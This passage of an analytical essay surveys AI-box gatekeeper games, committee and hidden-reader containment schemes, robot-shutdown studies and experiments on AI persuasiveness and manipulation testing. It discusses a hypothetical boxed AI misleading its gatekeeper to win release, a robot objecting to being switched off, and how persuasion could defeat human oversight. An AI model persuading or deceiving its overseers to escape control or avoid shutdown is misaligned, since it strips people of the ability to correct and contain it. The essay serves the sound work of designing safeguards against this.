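| Fjoelsvider, against Tuxedage | 2013 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| pinkgothic | 2015 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ra | 2024 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 13 | 7 | 6 |

The roughly even split of wins in the table is a poor estimate of a gatekeeper's chance of losing, because a gatekeeper who says no for two hours has nothing surprising to report. In 2013 Tuxedage wrote that people had played many games, but that he knew of AI wins only by Yudkowsky and himself. The table omits SoundLogic's earlier wins and those of several people who mentioned under Datawitch's post that they had won as gatekeepers. One of them asked whether such omissions biased the published record. If another 87 gatekeepers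 have won without writing about it, the AI's share of wins is 7%. The table may also omit AI wins, since a reply to Tuxedage's post pointed him to one he had not heard of.

The bets that gatekeepers offer also suggest that AI players' true win rate is low. Two people who read Datawitch's account were willing to risk $10,000 against an AI player's $1,000. At those odds, an AI player who really won seven games in thirteen would make nearly $5,000 a game on average, and one who won one game in eleven would break even. The first person to offer the bet predicted that nobody would take it.

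Money seems to have made a difference in the games. Five gatekeepers stood to lose hundreds or thousands of dollars, and one of them gave in. Russell, McFadzean, SoundLogic, Tarwedge and Datawitch, who had $40 or less at stake, all gave in. A large stake gives the gatekeeper a reason to refuse that no argument inside the story can remove. But the groups also differed in other ways, such as that everyone who staked a large sum was playing against someone already known to have won as the AI, and so had some warning. A real gatekeeper would have far more at stake, but not all of it would be a reason to refuse. If the doctor in the simulated town is benign, people could die because the gatekeeper refuses to release it, whereas gatekeepers in these games could lose money only by releasing the AI.

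The games are better evidence about overconfidence than about how often gatekeepers lose. Four gatekeepers estimated beforehand how likely they were to release the AI: 10% (SoundLogic), 2% (Alexei), less than 1% (the anonymous gatekeeper) and 0% (Tarwedge). The average was about 3%, but two of the four released it. Alexei won and still concluded that being unable to think of a persuasive argument is "a terrible method" of judging whether one exists. Four people are very few, and surprising games may have been more likely to be published, but nothing in the record suggests that a gatekeeper's confidence is a good guide to whether they will release the AI.

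### Whom the rules favour

Several rules help the AI player. The gatekeeper cannot leave, postpone the decision or ask a colleague. The AI player also decides the result of any test the gatekeeper runs inside the story. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can announce that the cure works, and if the gatekeeper inspects the AI's code, the AI player describes what it contains. A real team could check these claims independently. Alexei improved his position by taking this power for himself.

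Other rules make the AI player's task much harder than a real AI's. The player is human and cannot give the gatekeeper anything of real value. Datawitch points out that the gatekeeper has to hold out for only two hours, while guarding a real AI might be a full-time job with no end. The gatekeeper also loses only by knowingly releasing the AI, which excludes some of the most likely failures. For example, a gatekeeper who builds a molecular factory from the AI's blueprint would let a real AI out but would win under these rules.

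The biggest difference is that everyone knows the AI is pretend. One of Datawitch's readers asked how releasing a harmless housemate could show what anyone would do with a dangerous machine, and it may show very little. A gatekeeper who becomes absorbed in the story might give in out of curiosity, or because it seems a fitting end. Others have suspected that some gatekeepers gave in to make people take AI risk more seriously. An AI player who argued for release on those grounds would break the rule against real-world inducements. Yudkowsky wrote that he had kept to this rule in the 2002 games, but the transcripts are secret, so outsiders have to rely on the players' word. In pinkgothic's log, the AI player won without such an argument, but the gatekeeper was a friend who enjoyed role-playing.

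Some later players let someone else read the log and confirm that they had followed the rules. A reader of Datawitch's post suggested going a little further by having a trusted person report only whether the AI player had offered a bribe and whether the gatekeeper had given in for publicity. This would answer the most damaging doubts without publishing the private conversation.

The games also test a different gatekeeper from the one in Chalmers's plan. The gatekeeper in a game tries to refuse whatever happens, which is close to Yampolskiy's policy of never releasing the AI. The gatekeeper of the simulated town intends to release the doctor if it proves safe, so the doctor could get out by behaving well for years, which a two-hour game cannot test. Companies now make decisions of this kind when they release a model. Another of Datawitch's readers observed that people at the leading laboratories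 read a model's output and decide whether to let it have contact with the world, and that many of them probably think nobody could talk them into a bad decision.

### Committees and hidden readers

A single gatekeeper is easy to improve on, and Yudkowsky listed several variants for other people to try. In one, the AI must convince all or a majority of a committee. In another, any member can physically free the AI but is allowed to only if all agree. The AI may speak to any member in secret, and that member may report the conversation to the others, truthfully or not.

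The voting rule matters as much as the number of members. Suppose the AI has the same probability of persuading each of the three people in the town's office, and each decides independently.

| Chance of persuading each person | All three must agree | Two of three must agree | Any one can release it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 2.8% | 27% |
| 50% | 13% | 50% | 88% |
| 90% | 73% | 97% | 99.9% |

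Requiring a committee to agree unanimously before releasing the AI is a very good defence if each member would usually resist. Majority voting is worse than a single gatekeeper if the AI can persuade each member more often than not. In every case compared, letting any one of several people release the AI is worse than having a single gatekeeper.

Assuming that the members decide independently overstates how well the committee resists persuasion. If all three share a weakness or accept the same faulty safety test, a single message or performance may win them all over. The first member to change sides can also influence the others. A team could reduce these risks by choosing people with different views and having them vote before they talk.

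Another improvement is to have one person talk to the AI and others decide whether to release it. In *The AI Box Experiment*, a discussion on a game publisher's forum, a participant called Byzantine Laser noted that many real prisoners presumably argue for their release and very few get out that way. A guard who is persuaded can't open the prison's front gate alone. Byzantine Laser proposed the same for AI, with people who have little or no contact with it controlling its links to the outside world. Others compared the person who talks to the AI with a prison psychologist, who sees inmates every day but doesn't have the keys.

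The person who decides whether to release the AI still needs evidence. If that person reads transcripts, the AI can write for them as well as for whoever it is addressing. But if the AI does not know this reader exists, it cannot tailor anything to them or see how they react. Keeping the AI unaware of the reader prevents much of the leak of information into the simulation, and the team can still see everything the AI does.

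A hidden second reader also escapes the pressure of the live conversation. pinkgothic felt that the log conveyed little of the game's tension, and the first person to comment on it wrote that he would never have done what Tarwedge did. Yudkowsky kept his transcripts secret to avoid this reaction. In a gatekeeping system, the reader's distance is an advantage, because a message that persuades an exhausted gatekeeper at the end of a long evening may look weak to someone reading it the next morning. A hidden reader helps least against appeals that work on almost everyone. The same commenter thought that once an AI seemed sentient and not obviously evil, somebody would let it out.

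The second reader could also be a machine. *LLM Wardens* (2026) uses language models as third-party overseers of conversations in which someone may be trying to manipulate a person. A model can read every message without tiring, but the team then has to trust that the simulated AI cannot mislead the model.

### Switching off a robot

The people watching the simulated town may need to shut the doctor down as well as contain it. Experiments with robots suggest that people can find it hard to switch a machine off even when very little is at stake.

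Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching…*, had 85 people interact with a robot and then let them choose whether to switch it off. The robot behaved socially, imitating a person, with some participants and like a machine with others. In each condition, it either objected to being switched off or stayed silent, making four groups of about 21 people. Participants were more likely to leave the robot on if it objected.

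People liked the machine-like robot less and felt less stress after deciding whether to switch it off, yet those who heard it object hesitated longest of all four groups. Horstmann and colleagues had not expected this. Perhaps a plea is more startling from a machine that has shown no feelings before. If so, giving an AI a dull, businesslike manner would not protect an observer from a sudden appeal.

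*It was Tragic* (2025) summarises a study by Bartneck and colleagues (2007), which found that people hesitated more before switching off an intelligent, agreeable robot than a less intelligent and less agreeable one. In another experiment it describes, people with positive attitudes to robots were more likely to do what the robot asked, and people with negative attitudes were more likely to turn it off. A team choosing a gatekeeper could therefore benefit from asking candidates how they feel about robots.

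*It was Tragic* examines how people interpret a robot's ordinary shutdown movement. The robot made no plea, but participants interpreted the movement in dramatically negative terms. The movement was an outward leak that influenced observers unintentionally, since the robot had no information about them and no goals involving them.

These experiments are much better controlled than the AI-box games, but they test weaker resistance. The participants had no reason to fear the robot and had not resolved beforehand to switch it off. Leaving it on was harmless and required them to do nothing, whereas releasing an AI is a deliberate act that the gatekeeper knows may be disastrous. The results support the premise that observing a machine influences the observer, but they provide little evidence about whether persuasion can overcome a firm resolve.

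### Language models in the roles, and a missing experiment

Researchers can also give both roles to machines. Campedelli and colleagues (2024), in *I Want to Break Free!*, had language models play guards and prisoners in a setting inspired by the Stanford Prison Experiment, a 1971 study that Philip Zimbardo's team ended because the guards were abusing the prisoners. Their first research question was how far one AI agent could persuade another to get what it wanted. Such simulations are easy to repeat with different instructions, and no volunteer has to go through what Tuxedage's opponents did. But a language model playing a guard has no career to protect and does not fear what it might release. It may also give way for reasons that would not affect a person, so its decisions are a poor substitute for a human gatekeeper's.

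No published experiment appears to have tested a current chatbot that is trying to get out against human gatekeepers determined to refuse. This is surprising, because a capable AI player would now be easy to find. The people who played the AI found the role exhausting and mostly gave it up, whereas a chatbot could play thousands of games. A chatbot might also play the role better, since *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than expert humans on other subjects.

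Such an experiment could fix most of the games' faults. Researchers could recruit gatekeepers with no interest in publicising AI risk, pay them well for holding out, register every game in advance and publish every result. They could randomly assign gatekeepers to decide alone, with a committee or after a night's delay. Research ethics would limit what the chatbot could say, because several players of the games reported distress. Yudkowsky's rules free the AI player from all the usual ethical constraints on persuasion, and an experiment could not do the same.

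Even a large trial with no releases would leave some doubt. If *n* gatekeepers play and none releases the AI, the true release rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For 100 gatekeepers that is 3%, and for 1,000 it is 0.3%. A company with one gatekeeper might accept a risk of 0.3%, but if a thousand companies each had a boxed AI and a gatekeeper with that risk, about three would release it.

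## Experiments on how well AI persuades people

Outside the AI-box games, researchers have measured how well chatbots change people's opinions and whether they do it better than people. For some years the results conflicted. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled studies that compared human persuaders with language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The models did as well or better in some studies and worse in others, and context explained much of the difference.

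Many of the human opponents also had little skill or little reason to try. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave people a reason to try by paying them to persuade. The persuaders tried to steer people taking an online quiz towards particular answers, some right and some wrong. The language model succeeded more often than the paid humans with both kinds of answer, but those humans were still ordinary members of the public.

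### Contests with skilled persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* is the most thorough test so far of AI against skilled human persuaders. Kobi Hackenburg, a researcher at Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, and his colleagues ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, totalling 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. They preregistered all four, filing their plans before collecting any data so that they could not pick the most favourable analysis afterwards.

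In three of the experiments, each participant rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten positions on British policy. The software then paired them at random with an AI persuader, a human persuader, or a chatbot that talked about something neutral. The conversations were in text, and a typical one had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes. Participants were not told whether they were talking to a person or a machine. Afterwards they rated the position again. A persuader's effect is how many percentage points further its partners' ratings moved than the ratings of people who had the neutral chat.

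The human persuaders came from four groups. The random laypeople were ordinary survey workers. The tournament winners were roughly the best tenth of 1,154 people who had competed over four rounds to change strangers' minds. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy positions they expected to argue best and were paid for about eight hours of research. The professional canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations. In every group except the random laypeople, the best persuader won £1,000.

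| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI systems moved people by about 13 points, roughly one and a half times as far as the elite debaters did. Their lead over the debaters is plausibly between 3.1 and 6.1 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of each layperson and debater separately, and found no convincing sign that the averages hid a few exceptionally persuasive individuals. The highest individual estimate was 9.9 points.

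The participants whose situation was closest to the gatekeeper's were those who initially opposed the position they heard defended. After talking to an AI, 48% of them supported it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to people. Initial disagreement therefore gave little protection. Knowing the subject helped a little, since AI's lead over people was 7.0 points among participants who knew less and 5.4 among those who knew more.

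Practice against the AI did not let people catch up. For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made about 50% more factual claims. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance, and the AI's effect was still 4.1 points larger.

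### Making the AI write like a person

In the first experiment, the debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds over each, while the AI wrote 294 words and replied in under a second. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues also limited some of the AI persuaders to roughly the debaters' length and speed, with messages of about 55 words that arrived after about 92 seconds. The difference in persuasiveness between the limited AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a margin of about 1.7 points either way.

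This is direct evidence that narrowing an AI's output makes it less persuasive. The people watching the simulated town could slow down and shorten whatever the doctor says to them, which on these figures would remove its advantage over a very good human speaker. This is easier than most of the precautions proposed for boxed AIs, because it doesn't require proving anything about the AI's goals or keeping the outside world secret from it.

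But the handicapped AI was still about as persuasive as a trained debater. In this experiment, the unrestricted AI moved people by roughly 14 points and the handicapped one by roughly 10, so cutting the messages by four-fifths and slowing them down removed only about three-tenths of the effect. This limit would not protect a gatekeeper who would give in to a gifted human speaker.

The limit was also very loose by the standards of boxing proposals. At about one bit per character, a 55-word message carries roughly 300 bits, as much as ten months of daily yes-or-no answers. A conversation of six such messages carries about 2,000. The experiment therefore compared a very wide channel with a fairly wide one, and it did not test an oracle that can only choose from a prepared list. It suggests that persuasiveness falls much more slowly than the amount of text, at least at first.

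Hackenburg and colleagues changed length and speed together, so their result doesn't show which of them mattered. The difference is important to a team with a boxed AI because shortening messages removes material that the team could use to judge whether the AI is safe, while delaying them only takes time. If the delay is the main reason people are persuaded less, perhaps because it gives them time to think of objections, the team could keep the long messages and read them slowly.

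A more capable AI might also lose less of its advantage under these limits. These models were told to persuade by providing information, which works better in long messages, and with less room a model did the same thing on a smaller scale. Replies were delayed to match human typing speed, not to give the model more time to think. A mind like Vinge's fast prisoner would use those 92 seconds to search for the 55 words most likely to work on this particular reader. The result shows that current models' advantage comes from writing more and faster than people, but that may not be true of every future model.

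### Many claims, true or false

The handicap reduced the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. After controlling for the number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues could no longer detect a difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans.

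Participants' ratings fit this explanation. They rated the handicapped AI about 12 points lower both on the strength of its arguments and on how much they learned from it. They rated it only about 7 points lower on how well it understood them, and they found it *more* human. Human persuaders relied mainly on stories, the other person's values or careful listening in most of their conversations, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the factual ones.

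The explanation is probably incomplete. Judging by the size of their improvement, the coached debaters made only four or five claims per conversation, yet they were as persuasive as a handicapped AI that made about twelve, so their claims were more effective on average. Groups that make more claims also differ in other ways, and Hackenburg and colleagues did not randomly assign the number of claims on its own.

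They offer several possible reasons why more claims might persuade better. Each claim may add a little, or a long list may look like a strong case. A persuader who makes more claims may also be more likely to include the one that this listener is receptive to, which is how the doctor in the earlier example, with 64 appeals and no feedback, succeeds by trying many of them. The right defence depends on which explanation is correct. A gatekeeper who knows that long lists impress her can try to discount them, but if she has one particular weakness, it would be safer to limit how many arguments she hears.

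Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and people felt they had learned just as much from them. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether the listener thought the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

This weakens any plan that relies on observers noticing when an AI is deceiving them. The obvious remedy is to have someone else check the AI's claims. Hackenburg and colleagues identified the false claims with an automated system that extracted each claim and searched the web for evidence. A team watching a simulated town has an even better source for some claims, because the simulation's records show whether the doctor cured the patients it says it cured. But no record can confirm a promise about what the doctor will do after its release, and the decision to release it depends on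 that promise.

### Getting people to give money away

The fourth experiment measured donations instead of survey answers, because people can change a survey answer without giving anything up. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Before deciding, they talked to an AI, to one of 18 professional canvassers, or to a chatbot about an unrelated topic. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain concretely what a donation would achieve.

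Compared with the neutral chat, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence of the £1, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence. The AI's increase was 14.7 pence larger partly because it persuaded more people to give and partly because it persuaded those who gave to give more.

Hackenburg and colleagues had reason to doubt that the earlier results would carry over to behaviour. Other research had found that a conversation's effect on attitudes can be unrelated to its effect on actions, and that dense factual conversations are less effective at getting people to act. The AI still won, using a different kind of information. Its advantage therefore extends beyond what people are willing to say on a questionnaire, although the sum of money involved was tiny and many people already support the cause.

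### Months later

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again for a follow-up they had not preregistered. Among the 2,782 people who rated their opinions again, five to ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, participants received a new £1 to divide, and neither the AI's appeal nor the canvassers' had any detectable effect on what they gave.

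The small effect on opinions that remained months later is some evidence that people had really changed their minds, since anyone who was only trying to please the researchers would have had little reason to keep pretending for that long. The decline is reassuring for politics, unless people talk to persuasive AIs so often that the effects build up, which nobody has yet tested over a period of months.

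The decline is much less reassuring about a gatekeeper. She only has to stay persuaded long enough to release the doctor, and if she regrets it later, he will already be out. The decline does support a compulsory delay between her decision and the release, provided that the doctor cannot talk to her in the meantime. It is hard to say how long the delay should be, because a survey taken months later does not measure how much of the effect disappears in the first night or week.

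### Persuading people against their own interest

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor present the main challenge to the idea of superhuman persuasion. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI will remain a tool that people can control. They think there are few real-world mental tasks in which human limitations matter enough for AI to far outperform people, as it did in chess. In many other tasks, they think, chance limits what anyone can achieve, and people are already close to that limit.

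They give persuasion as an example and make a falsifiable prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people "to act against their own self-interest". They add that if they are right, controlling advanced AI becomes much easier. A boxed AI would then be no more dangerous to its gatekeeper than the skilled human persuaders whom prisons already hold.

The prediction compares AI with trained humans and covers only acts against self-interest. The new experiments test the comparison, but not for acts of that kind. They show that AI can clearly beat trained people at changing opinions and raising small donations, which is evidence against the general view that skilled human persuaders are already near the limit of how persuasive anyone can be. If the best debaters in the world move people by 8 points and an AI moves them by 13, the limit is higher than the debaters'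 results suggested.

The experiments don't test whether AI can persuade people to act against their own interests. Nobody loses anything by changing their mind about a policy. Narayanan and Kapoor had already criticised an earlier set of tests, in which people could give a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate to charity voluntarily. The same objection applies to giving away part of £1. Someone who does so has not acted against their interests in the way a gatekeeper would if she released an AI that went on to kill people.

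The result with the handicapped AI gives Narayanan and Kapoor's position some support. When the AI had to write at human length and speed, its lead over the best trained humans disappeared. On this evidence, current models have no deeper insight into how to persuade people than a coached debater has. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that people are at a disadvantage in speed, and they were unsure how much their prediction should allow for limits such as a human persuader's patience. Their prediction was particularly about *teams* of trained people with simple tools, which nobody has tested. Five or six debaters typing at once, with prepared notes, could produce about as much text as the AI did.

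This defence is of limited use to a gatekeeper, however, because she will face the AI at full speed unless her team has deliberately slowed it down. If an AI gets out by overwhelming her with 300-word messages, it makes no difference that a human could have written equally persuasive sentences.

Liu and colleagues' quiz comes closer to testing self-interest. Participants earned money for correct answers, so those whom the model steered to a wrong answer lost money. But they thought the answer was right, so they did not know they were acting against their interests. The study compared the model with persuaders who were also paid but not trained, so the result does not refute the prediction either.

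The quiz does show that "against their own self-interest" can mean two things. Persuading someone to do what they know will hurt them is extremely hard, and AI may never be much better at it than people are. Misleading someone about what will hurt them is much easier, and fraudsters do it regularly. The gatekeeper of the simulated town intends to release the doctor if it is safe, so a dangerous doctor only needs to mislead her about whether it is. The doctor could therefore still get out even if Narayanan and Kapoor are entirely right about the harder task.

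### From a survey volunteer to a gatekeeper

Even so, a gatekeeper differs greatly from the people in these experiments. The participants were volunteers paid about £12 an hour to have a conversation. They had no training, had made no resolution beforehand, and could change their answer without breaking a rule or explaining it to a colleague. A shift of 13 points on a 100-point scale might move someone from mild doubt to mild agreement about a policy, but it would not move a gatekeeper from "never" to "yes". She would need a much better reason to break a rule than to change a rating. The AI-box games did use people who meant to refuse, but they were few, and a human played the AI.

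Some differences favour the AI. A gatekeeper might talk to the doctor every day for years, rather than once for 14 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that their results may not hold for human persuaders whom the listener already knows and trusts, such as a friend or a family doctor. But after a year of watching the simulated doctor, the gatekeeper might know and trust it too.

The participants were not told that they were talking to a machine, but the gatekeeper would know. That knowledge may help less than expected. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. But a label on a policy message only identifies the writer, whereas a gatekeeper also knows that the machine stands to gain from persuading her.

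The tests also used models available by the spring of 2026, including GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two versions of Claude, and developers have since released more capable ones. The researchers assigned each model a position to persuade strangers of, and none was arguing for its own freedom. The results are best read as a minimum for what AI can do in a short text conversation about politics or charity, and as weak evidence about anything with higher stakes.

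### How laboratories treat the risk

OpenAI used to measure persuasion before it released a model. Its original 2023 framework for assessing dangerous capabilities had several levels of risk, and Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that recent models had reached "medium" for persuasion. The top level, "critical", was for a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. A boxed AI would need very nearly this ability against a gatekeeper who understood what she was doing, and Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not have it.

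In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. The new version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers only "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. To be tracked, a risk also has to be plausible, measurable, new, and either immediate or impossible to undo. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not meet these criteria and that many of its dangers need society-wide solutions. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for how models behave, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

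Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a policy research institute, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI seemed to be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its existing rules, and no longer as a core risk. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected more strongly in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He had considered the inclusion of persuasion one of the best things about the original framework, because similar documents from other laboratories left it out, and he noted that OpenAI had not even kept it as a subject for further research.

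OpenAI's reasons make sense if the danger is people using AI to influence voters, but they apply poorly to a boxed AI. Persuading a gatekeeper kills nobody directly, but it could remove the safeguard against every other danger on the list. The framework partly covers this risk in its research categories, which include a model's ability to undermine safeguards, for example by deception, and its ability to carry out long plans on its own, including by manipulating people where necessary. Still, a company that does not measure persuasion separately will find it harder to know when its own staff have become easy to persuade.

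The subject came up again in May 2026, largely because of new laws. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its obligations in California and the European Union, and the framework lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four kinds of systemic risk. Its examples are influence operations, election interference and other campaigns to manipulate the public. OpenAI defines capability tiers for the other three kinds and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. It has no tiers for manipulation, calls its approach to it "exploratory", and thinks that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand.

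Monitoring after release is a reasonable way to catch people who use a chatbot to run a propaganda campaign, because a campaign takes time and leaves traces. But this monitoring starts too late to protect the people who decide whether to release the model.

Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its safety framework, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its own as a "critical capability level", a threshold beyond which a model could do severe harm unless the company takes precautions. A representative told Axios that the company had developed new tests for harmful manipulation using human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

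The current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), sets the threshold at a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, with severe harm as a likely result. Google marks this threshold, too, as exploratory, and does not specify how many points would count as "substantially". The AI systems in Hackenburg's experiments changed beliefs systematically, and many people would call 13 points substantial, but British policy positions and a £1 bonus are not the high-stakes contexts Google means.

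Google DeepMind (2026) described in March how it tests models for manipulation. Researchers measure people's attitudes, then randomly assign them to a comparison group without AI, a model explicitly instructed to steer them, or a model without that explicit instruction. Afterwards they measure attitudes again and give people a chance to act. The tests measure both how well manipulation works and how likely a model is to manipulate people. The second measurement matters for a boxed AI because a model that could manipulate its observers but never tries to is much less dangerous than one that does so without being asked.

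Google assesses new frontier models against its thresholds before their first public release, and in October 2026 it published the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* on one of them. But its framework classes manipulation as misuse, in which a person uses the model against other people. A separate threshold, for models that might themselves undermine human control, concerns whether a model understands its situation and can get around basic oversight. Its definition does not mention persuasion, so neither threshold covers an AI that persuades its own overseers to trust it.

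## Experiments on what AI gains from knowing its audience and seeing reactions

Chalmers advised the makers of a simulated world to let in as little information about people as possible. According to Wood, he also said that the AI must not see how people react to it. If this advice is sound, an AI that knows less about its listener should be less persuasive. Researchers have run several experiments relevant to this prediction.

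Researchers ran these experiments to find out whether language models understand other minds, whether political campaigns could use the models to target voters, or why chatbots flatter their users, not to test whether a box could contain an AI. Any conclusion about a gatekeeper is therefore an inference from people who had little at stake and weren't guarding anything.

The inward leak can take four forms. An AI may know about people in general, know facts about one person, or see that person's reactions during a conversation. Its developers may also have used people's reactions to train it, in which case it can benefit from them without seeing anyone respond.

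### A game of choosing what to say

Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, devised a game in which they could either show the persuader what the other player, the target, was thinking or hide it. The two players discuss three proposals. In one scenario, the proposals concern AI policy, and each may affect safety, the speed of development and public trust, which makes nine facts in all. The persuader knows all nine, but the target doesn't know four of them at the start. The persuader wins if the target finally chooses the proposal the persuader wants.

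In the worked example, the persuader wants A and the target begins by preferring C. Two facts are enough to change the target's mind: A will speed up development, which the target likes, and C will make AI less safe, which the target dislikes. But B would speed up development and raise public trust, and the target likes both. If the persuader mentions this too, the target chooses B and the persuader loses.

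Saying everything therefore fails, and so does saying nothing. Of the nine facts, two have to come out, two must stay hidden and five make no difference. A persuader who states *n* facts at random, possibly repeating some, wins with probability

(7/9)^*n* × [1 − 2(6/7)^*n* + (5/7)^*n*].

The first factor is the chance of never stating a harmful fact. The second is the chance that both helpful facts have come up, given that no harmful one has. Their product peaks at only 7.5%, when *n* = 6.

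In the first experiment, the target was a "rational bot", a program that always chose the proposal that best fitted its assigned values and the information it had. Flattery and appeals to emotion or authority had no effect on it. It answered questions truthfully but gave no information unless asked. In some games the persuader could see the bot's information and values, and in others the persuader had to ask about them.

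OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from April 2025, won 65% of its games when it could see the knowledge and values of the bot it was trying to persuade, and 6% when it could not. Human persuaders did no worse without this information, winning 22% of games with it and 29% without it.

o3 failed although it could have had the information for the asking. When the bot's mind was hidden, o3 asked an average of 4.7 questions per game and stated 5.3 facts, whereas people asked 6.1 questions and stated 2.5 facts. It talked too much on the basis of too little. The precaution worked because of this weakness, which a later model may not share. A real box could go further than the game did, by making sure that nobody answers the AI's questions at all.

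### The same game against people

In the second experiment, volunteers took the bot's place. Moore and colleagues assigned them values to act on and paid them a dollar each time they made the best choice by those values. In the third, the volunteers acted on their own values, which they had described in a survey beforehand, and some persuaders could see their answers.

| Target | o3, mind hidden | o3, mind shown | Humans, mind hidden | Humans, mind shown |
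|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | 6% | 65% | 29% | 22% |
| People playing a role | 51% | 66% | 34% | 35% |
| People with their own values | 43% | 94% | 37% | 54% |

Against the role-players, o3 won 51% of its games when it could not see what they knew or wanted, and 66% when it could. That difference was small enough to be due to chance, as was o3's lead over human persuaders when it lacked this information.

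Moore and colleagues then worked out what the rational bot would have done after the same conversations. o3 won 51% of its games against people, but the same messages would have won 2% against the bot. People's choices were almost never worse for them than the bot's would have been, and were sometimes better. When two proposals looked equally good, the bot stuck with the one it had first preferred, whereas a person could choose the one the persuader wanted without being worse off. People also volunteered what they wanted, even though o3 asked them an average of only 0.4 questions per game.

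Hiding the target's mental state therefore stopped the model only when the target was immune to rhetoric. The bot also revealed little and never did the persuader a favour. The gatekeeper of the simulated town could copy those two habits by telling the doctor nothing about herself and deciding every close call against it, but she can't simply decide to be immune to rhetoric.

In the third experiment, where people acted on their own values, o3 won 10 of 23 games without the survey answers and 17 of 18 with them, a far larger benefit from personal information than it had gained against the role-players. But this result rests on 41 games, and Moore and colleagues had discarded about two-thirds of the games they collected, mostly because the target's first choice didn't match the values inferred from the survey. When they relaxed this rule, the benefit was no longer statistically significant.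 Under both rules, o3 outperformed human persuaders who saw the same answers.

### Conversations, fixed messages and personal data

A far larger set of experiments, later published in *Science*, found that personal information made little difference. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. They measured the effect in points on a scale from 0 to 100, as in the later contests with debaters and canvassers.

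They tested three ways of using personal data to persuade people. Some models received the person's initial rating and a written explanation of it. Others were trained on conversations labelled with such information and with facts such as age, gender and party. In the third, a scoring program used the same information to pick the reply most likely to persuade that person. The average gain over models without the data was 0.43 points, and no version gained more than 1 point.

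This could be because the game and the political conversations reward different things. In Moore and colleagues' game, one badly chosen fact can lose, so it helps to know what the target wants. A model arguing about policy can state twenty facts, and it does little harm if fifteen of them don't move the listener. Of the eight instructions Hackenburg and colleagues tried, the one to supply plenty of facts and evidence worked best. Moral reframing, which fits an argument to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's own experience, depend more on understanding the listener. Both did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* found that an AI held to human speed and length only tied with coached debaters, which also suggests that volume matters more than insight into the listener.

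The models without personal data still held a conversation in which people explained what they thought, so the 0.43 points measure how much personal data adds when the persuader can already read the person's replies. The comparison doesn't show how much the data would help a boxed AI that receives no replies.

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared conversations with a fixed 200-word message written by the same model. The conversation was 41% more persuasive with GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive with GPT-4.5. The message therefore had about two-thirds of the conversation's effect, even though the model saw no reactions. Seeing reactions can account for at most roughly the remaining third, and probably for less, because a nine-minute conversation also contains much more text than a single message.

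In the example with 64 appeals, the doctor used reactions to narrow down a list, which takes several exchanges. A persuader using this method should do better as the conversation goes on. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people for their opinion after every message from GPT-5. About half of them barely changed their opinion. The rest changed theirs a lot early on, then partly changed back. This pattern doesn't fit a successful search, but most of the conversations had only four exchanges, too few for much of a search.

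### Six facts about an opponent

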